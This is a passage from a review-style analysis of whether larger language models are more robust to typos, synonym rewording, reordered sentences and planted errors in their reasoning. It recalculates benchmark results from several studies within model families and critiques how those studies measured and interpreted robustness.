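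The main obstacle to a comparison is that no two of the 12 models differ only in size. The closest pairs are Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and the first Gemma, and Phi-3.5 and Phi-4, which differ in both size and generation. The table below gives results for these instruction-tuned models on MMLU with typing errors in half of the words. The drops and odds ratios come from the published scores. Guessing would give 25%.

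| Model | Original | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 46.0% | 40.5% | 5.5 points | 12% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.0% | 60.9% | 7.1 points | 10% | 17% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 56.9% | 52.3% | 4.6 points | 8% | 14% | 0.83 |
| Gemma (first generation), 7 billion | 50.2% | 43.6% | 6.6 points | 13% | 26% | 0.77 |
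| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 68.7% | 58.1% | 10.6 points | 15% | 24% | 0.63 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 76.9% | 70.1% | 6.8 points | 9% | 13% | 0.70 |

Kodavali and Singh cite the decline of the 8-billion-parameter Llama as evidence that robustness does not increase with size. That model loses more points than the 1-billion-parameter one but a smaller share of its score, especially after correction for guessing. Phi-4 beats the smaller Phi-3.5-mini on all four measures. The larger Gemma model does worse than the smaller one, but it is also older and less accurate to begin with. The base versions of the two Gemma models show the opposite result, with a relative drop of 10% for the smaller and 6% for the larger.

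Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between size and the chance-corrected drop on MMLU is about −0.4. Larger models tend to lose less, but 12 models are too few to distinguish a correlation of this strength from zero.

The other benchmarks add little evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B score 7.4% and 9.4% on the original questions, below the 10% expected from guessing, but 22.2% and 28.9% when 10% of the words contain typing errors. A fault in the original run is a more plausible explanation for this increase than a benefit from bad spelling, although Kodavali and Singh describe the model as especially robust because of it. Like the other models, both versions lose accuracy as the share of words with errors rises from 10% to 50%.

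On the original GPQA questions, 11 of the 12 models score between 24% and 34%. Guessing gives 25%, so most have little accuracy to lose. GPQA has only 448 questions, so the standard error is about 2 points. On MuSR, which has 756 questions about long stories, Phi-4 drops the most, from 50.1% to 40.3%, but it also starts with the highest score.

The type of task may also make size matter less. Kodavali and Singh left the answer options intact in these tests, so a model that can't read a word in the question may be able to infer it from the options. A model solving arithmetic problems has no such help, and misreading one word, such as "twice" or "each", can change the calculation.

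The losses differ so much because the noise differs in severity. Zhuo and colleagues tested four types of typing error and found that no single type reduced accuracy by more than 40%, but that applying all four to every eligible word reduced it to almost zero. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested milder errors, in which a typist hits a neighbouring key. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points from 71.8% in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, whereas Qwen3 8B lost 47 points in the harsher test.

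Milder noise can lower accuracy even in newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used samples of 1,000 questions, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding filler text barely changed its accuracy (84.0%), so the drops came from the corrupted words, not the extra length.

LANTERN and the two within-family studies therefore conflict much less than they seem to. Kodavali and Singh compared models that differ in much more than size, and such differences can easily hide a trend within a family. Size range alone does not explain the conflict, because the Qwen3 trend is already visible between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Kodavali and Singh's results do show that a larger model from one family need not be more robust than a smaller one from another. Llama 2 13B, for example, lost 11%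 of its MMLU score with typing errors in half of the words, compared with 8% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. None of these experiments tested whether size helps within a family when the noise is light and the questions are multiple-choice.

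## Synonyms and reordered sentences across 23 models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote three tests with synonyms and with reordered sentences, and ran 23 models on them. One of the tests is multiple-choice, and many of the models come in several sizes from one family, so the results allow a comparison that Kodavali and Singh could not make. Kostić and colleagues conclude that bigger models are not necessarily more robust, and that they are less robust on the multiple-choice test. Their published scores support the first claim better than the second, because within families the larger models lose about the same share of their above-chance accuracy as the smaller ones, or a somewhat smaller share.

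### Two ways to rewrite a question

To create the synonym versions, Kostić and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to replace words in every test item with suitable synonyms, preserve the meaning, leave technical terms alone, and list its substitutions.

The reorderings keep the words and change the grammar. A parser, a program that labels the parts of a sentence, found the subject, objects and clauses of each sentence. A set of rules then determined which of eight changes the sentence allowed. The eight form four pairs:

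- active to passive, and back
- "that she left is odd" to "it is odd that she left", and back
- "which theory does this express?" to "this expresses which theory?", and back
- "gave him the book" to "gave the book to him", and back

Where several changes were possible, the program picked one at random. Llama 3.3 70B then carried it out, in the main clause only.

| Test | Task | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
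| MMLU | Exam questions with four options | 15,858 questions | Accuracy |
| SQuAD | Finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage | 1,000 questions | Exact match, F1 and SAS |
| AMEGA | Free-text answers about 20 clinical cases | 135 questions with 1,337 marking criteria | Up to 50 points, awarded by a language model |

The three SQuAD scores differ in strictness. Exact match requires the reference answer and nothing else, F1 gives credit for overlapping words, and SAS (semantic answer similarity) gives credit for similar meaning.

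The models range from a Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters to a Qwen3 with 235 billion. None was given worked examples. Synonyms lowered the average MMLU score by 7.7 points, while reordered sentences lowered it by 1.6. The gap was much smaller on SQuAD, where F1 fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with reordered sentences. On AMEGA, the losses were 1.3 and 0.5 points out of 50, respectively.

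Kostić and colleagues infer that models rely more on particular words than on grammar. But in the published MMLU example, the synonyms also change the wording of the answer options, while the reordering leaves the options unchanged. On SQuAD, where the instructions required the answer string in the passage to stay unchanged, synonyms still hurt performance more than reordering does, but by a much smaller margin.

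### A correlation of 0.84

To measure the effect of size, Kostić and colleagues correlated each model's drop in score with the logarithm of its parameter count. With synonyms, the correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, is 0.84 on MMLU, −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA. With reordered sentences, it is 0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. Larger models therefore tend to lose more points on MMLU and fewer on the other two tests, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that the effect of size depends on the task. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) similarly claim that larger and higher-scoring models are more sensitive, based on 26 models tested on reworded MMLU questions.

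Seventeen of the 23 models have public parameter counts, and the MMLU correlation across those 17 is also 0.84. Most of that correlation comes from three models. Gemma 3 270M scores 13.3% on the original questions and gains 0.3 points with synonyms. Llama 3.2 1B scores 25.7% and loses 0.9 points, and Gemma 3 1B scores 38.8% and loses 2.7. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first two models had little or no accuracy above that level to lose, and the 13.3% score suggests that Gemma 3 270M often fails to give a usable answer. Gemma 3 1B was 13.8 points above the guessing level, and the loss of 8 or 9 points typical of larger models would have removed more than half of that margin.

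Without these three models, the correlation falls to about 0.64. The nine models with at least 12 billion parameters all lose between 8.4 and 9.7 points, although the largest is about 20 times the size of the smallest.

Original accuracy predicts the drop better than size does. Across the same 17 models, the correlation between the original MMLU score and the drop is about 0.97. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) found an almost identical relationship in a separate experiment, which tested eight models on 500 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K and a set of harder mathematics problems, with an average of 20 rewordings per question. A question counted as lost if a model solved the original but failed at least one rewording, and as gained if it failed the original but solved at least one. Losses minus gains had a correlation of 0.98 with original accuracy. The paper notes that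 a weak model has few correct answers to lose.

Such a line can appear even if all models are equally sensitive to rewording. Suppose that, for every model, rewording turns the same share *a* of correct answers wrong and the same share *b* of wrong answers correct. A model with original accuracy *A* then has a net loss of *aA* − *b*(1 − *A*), which increases linearly with *A*.

The stronger models in that experiment lost a smaller share of their correct answers. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b solved 95% of the original questions and lost 57 points on the altered ones, which is 60% of what it had solved. Mistral 7B solved 48% and lost 46 points, or 94% of what it had solved. Thakur and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to phrasing does not fade as models improve, which is true of the points lost but not of the share of correct answers lost.

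Very weak models can distort other measures too. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice tests. They measured consistency as how often a model chose the same option for the original question and all five paraphrases. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among the smaller models.

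Some of the small models were probably consistent because they ignored the question. Six of them have almost identical scores on every test, between 22% and 27%, as they would if each always chose the same option number. A model that does this is perfectly consistent, and rewording the question can't lower its score.

### The MMLU drop within families

The original scores and the drops in points in the next table come from Kostić and colleagues. The other columns are recalculations they did not publish. All the models are instruction-tuned. The chance-corrected drop assumes that guessing yields 25% accuracy, and the two smallest models are omitted because their accuracy is not meaningfully above that level.

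| Model | Original | With synonyms | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 38.8% | 36.1% | 2.7 points | 7% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2% | 51.5% | 5.7 points | 10% | 18% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 71.2% | 62.5% | 8.7 points | 12% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 67.0% | 9.5 points | 12% | 18% | 0.62 |
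| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.0% | 56.3% | 9.7 points | 15% | 24% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 77.2% | 68.8% | 8.4 points | 11% | 16% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5% | 76.1% | 9.4 points | 11% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 58.0% | 51.0% | 7.0 points | 12% | 21% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 54.7% | 8.1 points | 13% | 21% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.4% | 71.1% | 9.3 points | 12% | 17% | 0.60 |
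| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 81.4% | 71.8% | 9.6 points | 12% | 17% | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 86.1% | 76.4% | 9.7 points | 11% | 16% | 0.52 |

Gemma 3 is the cleanest series because its four models are all dense and belong to one generation. Its absolute drop more than triples between 1 and 27 billion parameters, matching the trend across all the models. Correcting for guessing removes this trend within the family. The smallest model loses 2.7 of its 13.8 points above the guessing level and the largest loses 9.5 of its 51.5, slightly under a fifth in both cases.

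The uncorrected relative drop rises from 7% to 12%, so the smallest Gemma looks the most robust, but most of its score could come from guessing.

In the other families, the largest model has the smallest corrected drop or ties for it. The corrected drop falls from 24% to 16% in Qwen3 and from 21% to 17% in Llama. Sampling error would not explain differences this large. With 15,858 questions, the standard error of a corrected drop is below 2 percentage points for every model in the table except Gemma 3 1B, where it could be as high as 4.

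However, the models in each family differ in more than size. The Llama models come from three different releases. In Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model is dense, and the other two are mixtures of experts with about 3 and 22 billion active parameters. The corrected drops in Qwen3 are 16% at about 3 billion active parameters, 24% at 4 billion and 16% at about 22 billion, so they show no trend with active size.

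Three Mistral models with 8, 24 and about 123 billion parameters have corrected drops of 21%, 18% and 17%, but they too belong to different product lines. OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their proprietary models, but they sell cheaper, presumably smaller versions. In each of three pairs, the cheaper model has the larger drop. GPT-5-nano loses 23% and GPT-5-mini 17%, GPT-4.1-nano loses 17% and GPT-4.1-mini 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite loses 22% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15%.

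By contrast, the odds ratios worsen with model size in every series, as does the relative rise in errors. With synonyms, Gemma 3 27B makes 40% more mistakes, while the 1-billion-parameter model makes 4% more. Guessing makes the odds ratios of weak models look better, but correcting for it does not reverse the trend in Gemma 3. If synonyms made every question harder by the same amount for every model, the relative drop in accuracy, corrected for guessing, should shrink markedly as the models become more accurate. In Gemma 3 it stays level, so the larger models lose more accuracy than this added difficulty alone would predict.

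In every family, the larger model scores higher on the altered questions, so someone choosing a model within a family has less to worry about. Synonyms leave the MMLU ranking of all 23 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the original and altered orders.

Larger size appears to help more when sentences are reordered, though the drops are small. The corrected relative drop is 6% for Llama at 3 and 8 billion parameters and 3% at 70 billion. For Gemma 3, it is 6%, 4%, 5% and 3% from smallest to largest. The smallest Gemma's drop of 0.8 points is not statistically significant, so its 6% figure could easily be zero.

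### SQuAD and AMEGA

SQuAD has no answer options, so its scores need no correction for guessing. The original scores and drops are published figures, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Model | Exact match, original | Exact match, synonyms | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio | F1, original | F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 64.7% | 60.5% | 4.2 points | 6% | 0.84 | 77.6 | 4.4 |
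| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 points | 5% | 0.79 | 89.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 81.9% | 77.7% | 4.2 points | 5% | 0.77 | 91.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.1% | 71.8% | 4.3 points | 6% | 0.80 | 90.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.3% | 63.5% | 5.8 points | 8% | 0.77 | 85.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 76.2% | 71.8% | 4.4 points | 6% | 0.80 | 88.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 71.1% | 69.0% | 2.1 points | 3% | 0.90 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
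| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 75.4% | 72.0% | 3.4 points | 5% | 0.84 | 87.2 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 points | 7% | 0.78 | 86.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82.3% | 77.2% | 5.1 points | 6% | 0.73 | 92.6 | 3.5 |

Qwen3 improves steadily with total size on every measure. The smallest and largest models have similar original scores, so unequal starting points don't explain the improvement. The sample is small, however, and each drop has a standard error of about one point, judging from which drops reach statistical significance. The differences between neighbouring sizes are therefore within the noise, but the 3.7-point difference between the smallest and largest models is about two and a half times its standard error.

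Gemma 3's exact-match results hardly change with model size. By F1, the 1-billion-parameter model does worse than the others, which perform about equally. Llama doesn't improve with size on either score. Only one of the three families therefore shows the benefit of size that the overall correlation of −0.47 suggests.

That correlation also depends on the choice of score. For the 17 models with public sizes, the recalculated correlation is about +0.2 with exact match, −0.4 with F1 and −0.6 with SAS. The positive value comes from the 270-million-parameter Gemma, which scores 20.8% by exact match on the original questions and loses only 0.9 points when they are altered. Exact match also penalises wordy answers. This may be why, on the original questions, Gemma 3 27B scores lower than the 12-billion-parameter model by exact match but almost the same by F1.

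Larger Gemma 3 models are more robust to reordered sentences on SQuAD. The 1-billion-parameter model loses 5.3 F1 points, while the larger models lose 3.3, 3.0 and 2.8. Most of the improvement occurs between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3's loss shrinks with size from 2.7 points to 2.3 and 1.8.

The AMEGA results add very little evidence about the effect of size. With synonyms, only nine of the 23 models have a statistically significant drop, and none of the four Gemma 3 models or three Qwen3 models is among them. The Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, lose 0.7, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.2 points from original scores between 26.9 and 35.4. The Qwen3 models lose 1.0, 0.1 and 0.3 points from original scores between 34.2 and 37.3.

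The negative correlation comes mainly from the two weakest models. Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters falls from 15.7 to 11.7 points, and Llama 3.2 1B from 22.2 to 19.7. The published correlation is −0.67, but recalculating it from the published scores of the 17 models gives about −0.55, and excluding those two models gives about −0.1. These drops make larger size look helpful for robustness on AMEGA. Very small models have the opposite effect on MMLU, where their scores have no room to fall and larger size therefore looks harmful.

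### "Ladder of necessities"

All these comparisons assume that the rewritten questions still have the same correct answers. The MMLU example that Kostić and colleagues print gives some reason to doubt this. It asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the usual name of Maslow's theory, but the synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". Among the wrong options, "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit" and "Goal-setting" becomes "Objective-establishing".

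Llama 3.3 70B replaced technical terms despite instructions to keep them. Where it changed "hierarchy" to "ladder", a well-informed person can still find the answer, because both have levels. But a question that required telling expectancy-value theory from goal-setting theory might become impossible to answer if "expectancy-value" were changed to "anticipation-benefit", a name nobody uses for the theory. A model that failed such a question would not have shown a weakness in understanding synonyms.

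Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites, so the share of damaged questions is unknown. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found high rates of damage in similar material. People judged 4,452 rewrites of short texts from a test of social bias, and accepted 77% of the synonym versions written by GPT-4o and 62% of those by DeepSeek-V3.1. Many of the rejected versions only sounded unnatural, but 41% of GPT-4o's and 53% of DeepSeek's were rejected for changing the meaning. That is roughly 9% and 20% of all the synonym versions each model wrote.

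Those rates are uncertain because the judges often disagreed about synonyms. Their agreement was 0.23 for GPT-4o's versions and 0.16 for DeepSeek's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) reports a human check of rewrites that imitate people writing in English as a second language. Only 60% to 73% of the rewrites, depending on the setting, kept both the meaning and the key information. The paper therefore attributes part of the score changes to damage to the tasks.

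Some studies take more care to ensure that rewritten problems are equivalent to the originals. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues counted a rewrite as equivalent only if it kept the same correct answer and the information needed to find it. They had people and a language model check the four kinds of word-level edit most likely to fail this standard. Thakur and colleagues used another model to discard rewrites that changed the answer, but they acknowledge that they never compared its judgements with people's.

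The published MMLU scores allow a rough upper limit on the damage. Suppose the synonyms spoil a share *d* of the questions so badly that every model has to guess, and have no other effect. With *A* for original accuracy, *B* for altered accuracy and *g* for the guessing level, as before, a model's altered accuracy would be

*B* = (1 − *d*)*A* + *dg*

Rearranging gives (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *g*) = *d*, so the chance-corrected relative drop would equal the share of spoiled questions and be the same for every model. Among the models that score clearly above chance, the smallest such drop is about 15%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the damage affects all models alike, the share of spoiled questions can hardly be higher than that.

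This simple account fits Gemma 3 well. It predicts that the corrected drop stays level while the odds ratio worsens as accuracy rises, and the table shows both. But at least part of GPT-5-nano's loss must come from the model rather than from damage to the questions. GPT-5-nano loses 10.2 points and GPT-4.1-nano loses 7.8, even though they start from almost the same score (69.6% and 69.9%) and answer the same rewritten questions.

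Damaged questions also tend to hide differences between sizes, because they add the same loss to each model's corrected drop. If *d* is the true share of damaged questions and *r* is the corrected drop, the loss on the intact questions is (*r* − *d*) / (1 − *d*). Llama's corrected drops of 21% at 8 billion parameters and 17% at 70 billion would become 13% and 8% if a tenth of the questions were damaged, and 8% and 2% if the share were 15%. Nobody has measured this share, so the same data could fit either a slight benefit of size or a large one.

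Llama 3.3 70B both rewrote the questions and took the test, which could have given it an advantage with its own wording. The scores show no sign of this. Llama's score fell 9.3 points from 80.4%, while GPT-5-mini and Mistral Large, which both started at 80.0%, fell 9.3 and 9.4 points.

A simple way to limit the damage is to reword only the question, as Lunardi and colleagues did. On MMLU, 28 of their 34 models still scored lower, so damaged options are not the only problem. Chataigner and colleagues also left the options unchanged in eight MMLU subjects. Their models include three sizes of Gemma 3.

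| Gemma 3 model | Original | Controlled rewording | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23.9% | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| 4 billion | 32.3% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 12 billion | 56.7% | 55.5% | 54.3% |

With free rewording, the 12-billion-parameter model loses about 7% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 19% when Kostić and colleagues used synonyms in both the question and the options. Controlled rewording makes one prescribed kind of change at a time, such as substituting synonyms or switching to the passive. Averaged over five kinds of change, the loss is about 4%, but this figure is too low because a filter restored the original text wherever it found no acceptable version.

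The contrast suggests that the rewritten options account for much of the larger loss, although the two experiments also differ in prompts, subjects and original scores. It is unclear from the table whether size helps. Only the largest model loses accuracy, but the other two had little accuracy to lose, since the smallest scores no better than guessing and the middle one is only 7 points above it.

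## Wrong steps placed in the model's working

All the experiments described so far alter the question. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) leaves the GSM8K question unchanged and gives the model a partly written solution to finish, sometimes with a mistake in it. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and another friend then takes half of the total. The correct partial solution works out 14 × 3 = 42 and 42 + 14 = 56. In the altered version, the second sum is 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

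In this test, the problem and its answer stay the same, but the model has to avoid relying on the working it is continuing, which contains wrong steps. A model that could solve the problem unaided may still fail by treating those steps as correct. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the baseline is the model's accuracy when continuing a correct partial solution, which is easier than starting from nothing.

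Aravindan and Kejriwal made five kinds of alteration:

- **Arithmetic error.** One equation gets a wrong result, as in Mark's problem.
- **Unit conversion.** A result appears in another unit, such as 9,600 seconds where the question asks for minutes.
- **Wrong suggestion.** After a correct equation, a sentence claims that the problem's author thinks the result is different, for example that 14 − 12 = 4. The paper calls this sycophancy, although it is closer to an appeal to authority than to flattery.
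- **Skipped steps.** The solution breaks off early with "Therefore, the answer is:", which invites the model to answer at once.
- **Superfluous steps.** The correct solution stays in place, with irrelevant remarks between its steps.

### Losses by model

Each cell gives a model's accuracy in percent with the correct partial solution, then with the altered one. Each kind of alteration had about 100 problems.

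| Model | Parameters (active) | Arithmetic error | Unit conversion | Wrong suggestion | Skipped steps | Superfluous steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 86 → 79 | 78 → 63 | 99 → 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 | 95 → 88 | 91 → 91 | 95 → 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 73 | 92 → 89 | 89 → 89 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98 → 69 | 95 → 89 | 98 → 96 | 96 → 86 | 96 → 99 |
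| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion (17) | 99 → 94 | 97 → 92 | 98 → 100 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 98 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion (22) | 99 → 96 | 100 → 93 | 99 → 98 | 98 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion (41) | 97 → 89 | 97 → 96 | 96 → 95 | 97 → 97 | 98 → 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion (37) | 98 → 92 | 96 → 90 | 100 → 98 | 98 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 | 97 → 99 | 97 → 97 | 100 → 96 |
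| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Undisclosed | 99 → 95 | 98 → 95 | 99 → 98 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 | 98 → 94 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 | 99 → 100 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 99 |
| GPT-5.2 | Undisclosed | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 99 |

The drops that the paper marks with a percent sign are in percentage points. With arithmetic errors in the working, Gemma 3 4B loses 56 points, or 59% of its original score. Ministral 3B loses 58 points (72.5%), Llama 3.1 8B loses 35 (36%) and Qwen3 235B loses 3 (3%).

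Treating each pair of scores as two independent samples of 100 gives a standard error for the drop of 5 or 6 points for the small models with arithmetic errors and 2 to 4 points for most of the large ones. The small models' drops are therefore much too large to be noise, but most of the differences among the large models could be noise. The paper's significance marks are hard to interpret, because it marks a 6-point drop as significant at the 99% level but leaves Llama's 35-point drop unmarked.

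Some of the stronger models explicitly point out the error. When a partial solution stated that 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large began by reviewing the solution and reached the correct value, 33, without mentioning the mistake.

### Converted units and superfluous remarks

In Aravindan and Kejriwal's table, the four models with published parameter counts above 100 billion lose between 1 and 7 points of accuracy to unit conversion, and GPT-5.2 loses 8. Only Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini lose 20 points or more. These results contradict the paper's claim that even the largest models lose 20% to 30% of their accuracy. The large models lose about as much to arithmetic errors, so unit conversion stands out mainly because most of the small models lose much less accuracy to it than to arithmetic errors.

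The remaining losses may occur because a changed unit is harder to detect than a false sum. A model can catch a false sum by recalculating it, but 160 minutes really are 9,600 seconds, so the model has to compare the unit with the one in the question. Some questions don't specify a unit. In one, the model must work out how much time a girl has left after her homework. The reference answer is 30, for minutes, and a scorer that looks only for this number would reject the equivalent 1,800 seconds. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution about the unit results for this reason.

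Almost no model does worse when superfluous steps are added to the working. In the published examples, the text still contains every correct step, including the last equation, so the model only has to repeat the result. The irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp questions lowered accuracy far more, but there the models had to decide what to ignore before any working existed. Superfluous steps can still cause an occasional error. After several irrelevant remarks about ice hockey, Ministral 8B halved the correct average of 92 and answered 46.

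The small effect of wrong suggestions may have a similar explanation, because the correct equation appears next to the false one and many of the false equations are absurd. In one, the author believes that three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528.

### A line through thirteen models

For each kind of alteration, Aravindan and Kejriwal plot the drop against the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count and fit a straight line. The slope is how much the drop changes when size increases tenfold. The last two columns are recalculated from the published scores.

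| Alteration | Average drop | Published slope | Slope, eight models of known size | Slope without Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18.0 points | −17.0 | −21.0 | −15.0 |
| Unit conversion | 8.6 points | −3.9 | −6.0 | −0.8 |
| Wrong suggestion | 2.8 points | −3.2 | −3.6 | −3.4 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 points | −3.1 | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| Superfluous steps | 0.4 points | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

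Only the slope for arithmetic errors is both steep and stable. The slope for unit conversion errors nearly disappears when one model is removed. A slope also can't be steep where even the small models lose little accuracy, so the differences between the five kinds of error partly reflect how much damage each kind does.

Even for arithmetic errors, a straight line is a poor fit for the relationship between model size and points lost. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lose between 29 and 58 points, while those with 109 to 685 billion lose between 3 and 8, with no trend within the larger group. The data include no model of known size between the two groups.

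Five of the 13 model sizes are guesses. The published slopes are based on 1 trillion parameters for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 1.5 trillion for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Another version of the paper uses 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion for most closed models, but about 8 billion for GPT-4o mini, less than a hundredth of the published figure. Instead of the drop in accuracy, that version uses the ratio of accuracy on altered problems to accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Its slopes are positive because a higher ratio means more robustness. They are 0.194 for arithmetic errors, 0.065 for unit conversion, 0.031 for skipped steps, 0.026 for wrong suggestions and 0.006 for superfluous steps.

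The effect of size is also uncertain because the four largest of the eight models of known size are all mixtures of experts. Across the eight, the slope for arithmetic errors is −21 points when size is measured by total parameters and −51 when it is measured by active parameters.

That other version calls its regression a fixed-effects model but doesn't name any fixed effects. The term would normally mean that each family has its own baseline, so only comparisons within a family determine the slope. A plain straight-line fit with one point per model reproduces all five slopes in the table, so the slopes are not adjusted for family.

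That adjustment would leave little to analyse. The two Llama models come from different generations, as do the two GPT models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 belong to the same generation, but Anthropic does not publish their sizes, and the difference between their results with arithmetic errors (a loss of 4 points and a gain of 1) is within the noise.

Mistral is the only family with several models of known size. With arithmetic errors in the working, its models lose 58, 29 and 8 points from smallest to largest, or 72.5%, 30% and 8% of their original scores. Both differences between successive sizes exceed three standard errors. The odds ratios are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.25, so the largest model is the most robust on every measure, while the order of the other two again depends on the measure. The size comparison is imperfect because the largest model is a mixture of experts and the smallest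 may come from an older release. The regression therefore supports the claim that, across models, those below 10 billion parameters are much worse at catching arithmetic errors, but only Mistral provides evidence for this within a family.

### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) provides a better comparison by size. It reports tests of nine open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Four of them are different sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen, a series of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1.

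The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect problems that all the models solve: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.
2. Cut a model's own reasoning after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
3. Alter it at that point, for example by adding a wrong step that another model has written.
4. Let the original model continue eight times and count the correct answers.

One alteration adds a correct step from another model and serves as a near-control. The table shows the share of mathematics continuations that were correct after the working was cut at 10%. The brackets show the drop from the near-control in percentage points.

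| R1-Distill-Qwen | Correct step | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Start of unrelated reasoning | Own reasoning rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 85.1% | 81.6% (3.5) | 73.0% (12.1) | 82.5% (2.6) | 79.1% (6.0) |
| 7 billion | 97.4% | 96.8% (0.6) | 93.2% (4.2) | 94.9% (2.5) | 86.3% (11.1) |
| 14 billion | 99.0% | 98.8% (0.2) | 98.0% (1.0) | 91.8% (7.2) | 81.3% (17.7) |
| 32 billion | 98.8% | 97.5% (1.3) | 94.4% (4.4) | 94.1% (4.7) | 83.2% (15.6) |

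Von Recum and colleagues conclude that robustness improves with model size. For wrong steps, nearly all of the improvement comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the smallest model's failures are not caused by the wrong step. It fails in 15% of continuations even after a correct step, probably in part because some of its original successes were luck.

The difference between model sizes is clearer when errors are repeated. On the logic problems, the models received up to five wrong steps and wrote a paragraph of reasoning after each one.

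| R1-Distill-Qwen | One wrong step | Five wrong steps | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 63.4% | 45.6% | 17.8 points | 28% | 0.48 |
| 7 billion | 94.2% | 84.9% | 9.3 points | 10% | 0.35 |
| 14 billion | 98.4% | 93.4% | 5.0 points | 5% | 0.23 |
| 32 billion | 98.9% | 94.7% | 4.2 points | 4% | 0.20 |

Both drops shrink with each increase in model size, but the odds ratio worsens. The two measures disagreed in the same way on many of the reworded and renumbered questions.

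Recovery seems to depend mostly on which model continues the reasoning. When QwQ-32B, a stronger model from the Qwen developers, continued the interrupted reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, most of its answers were correct on 97% of problems. The small model achieved this on only 67% of problems when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, and on 65% when it continued its own.

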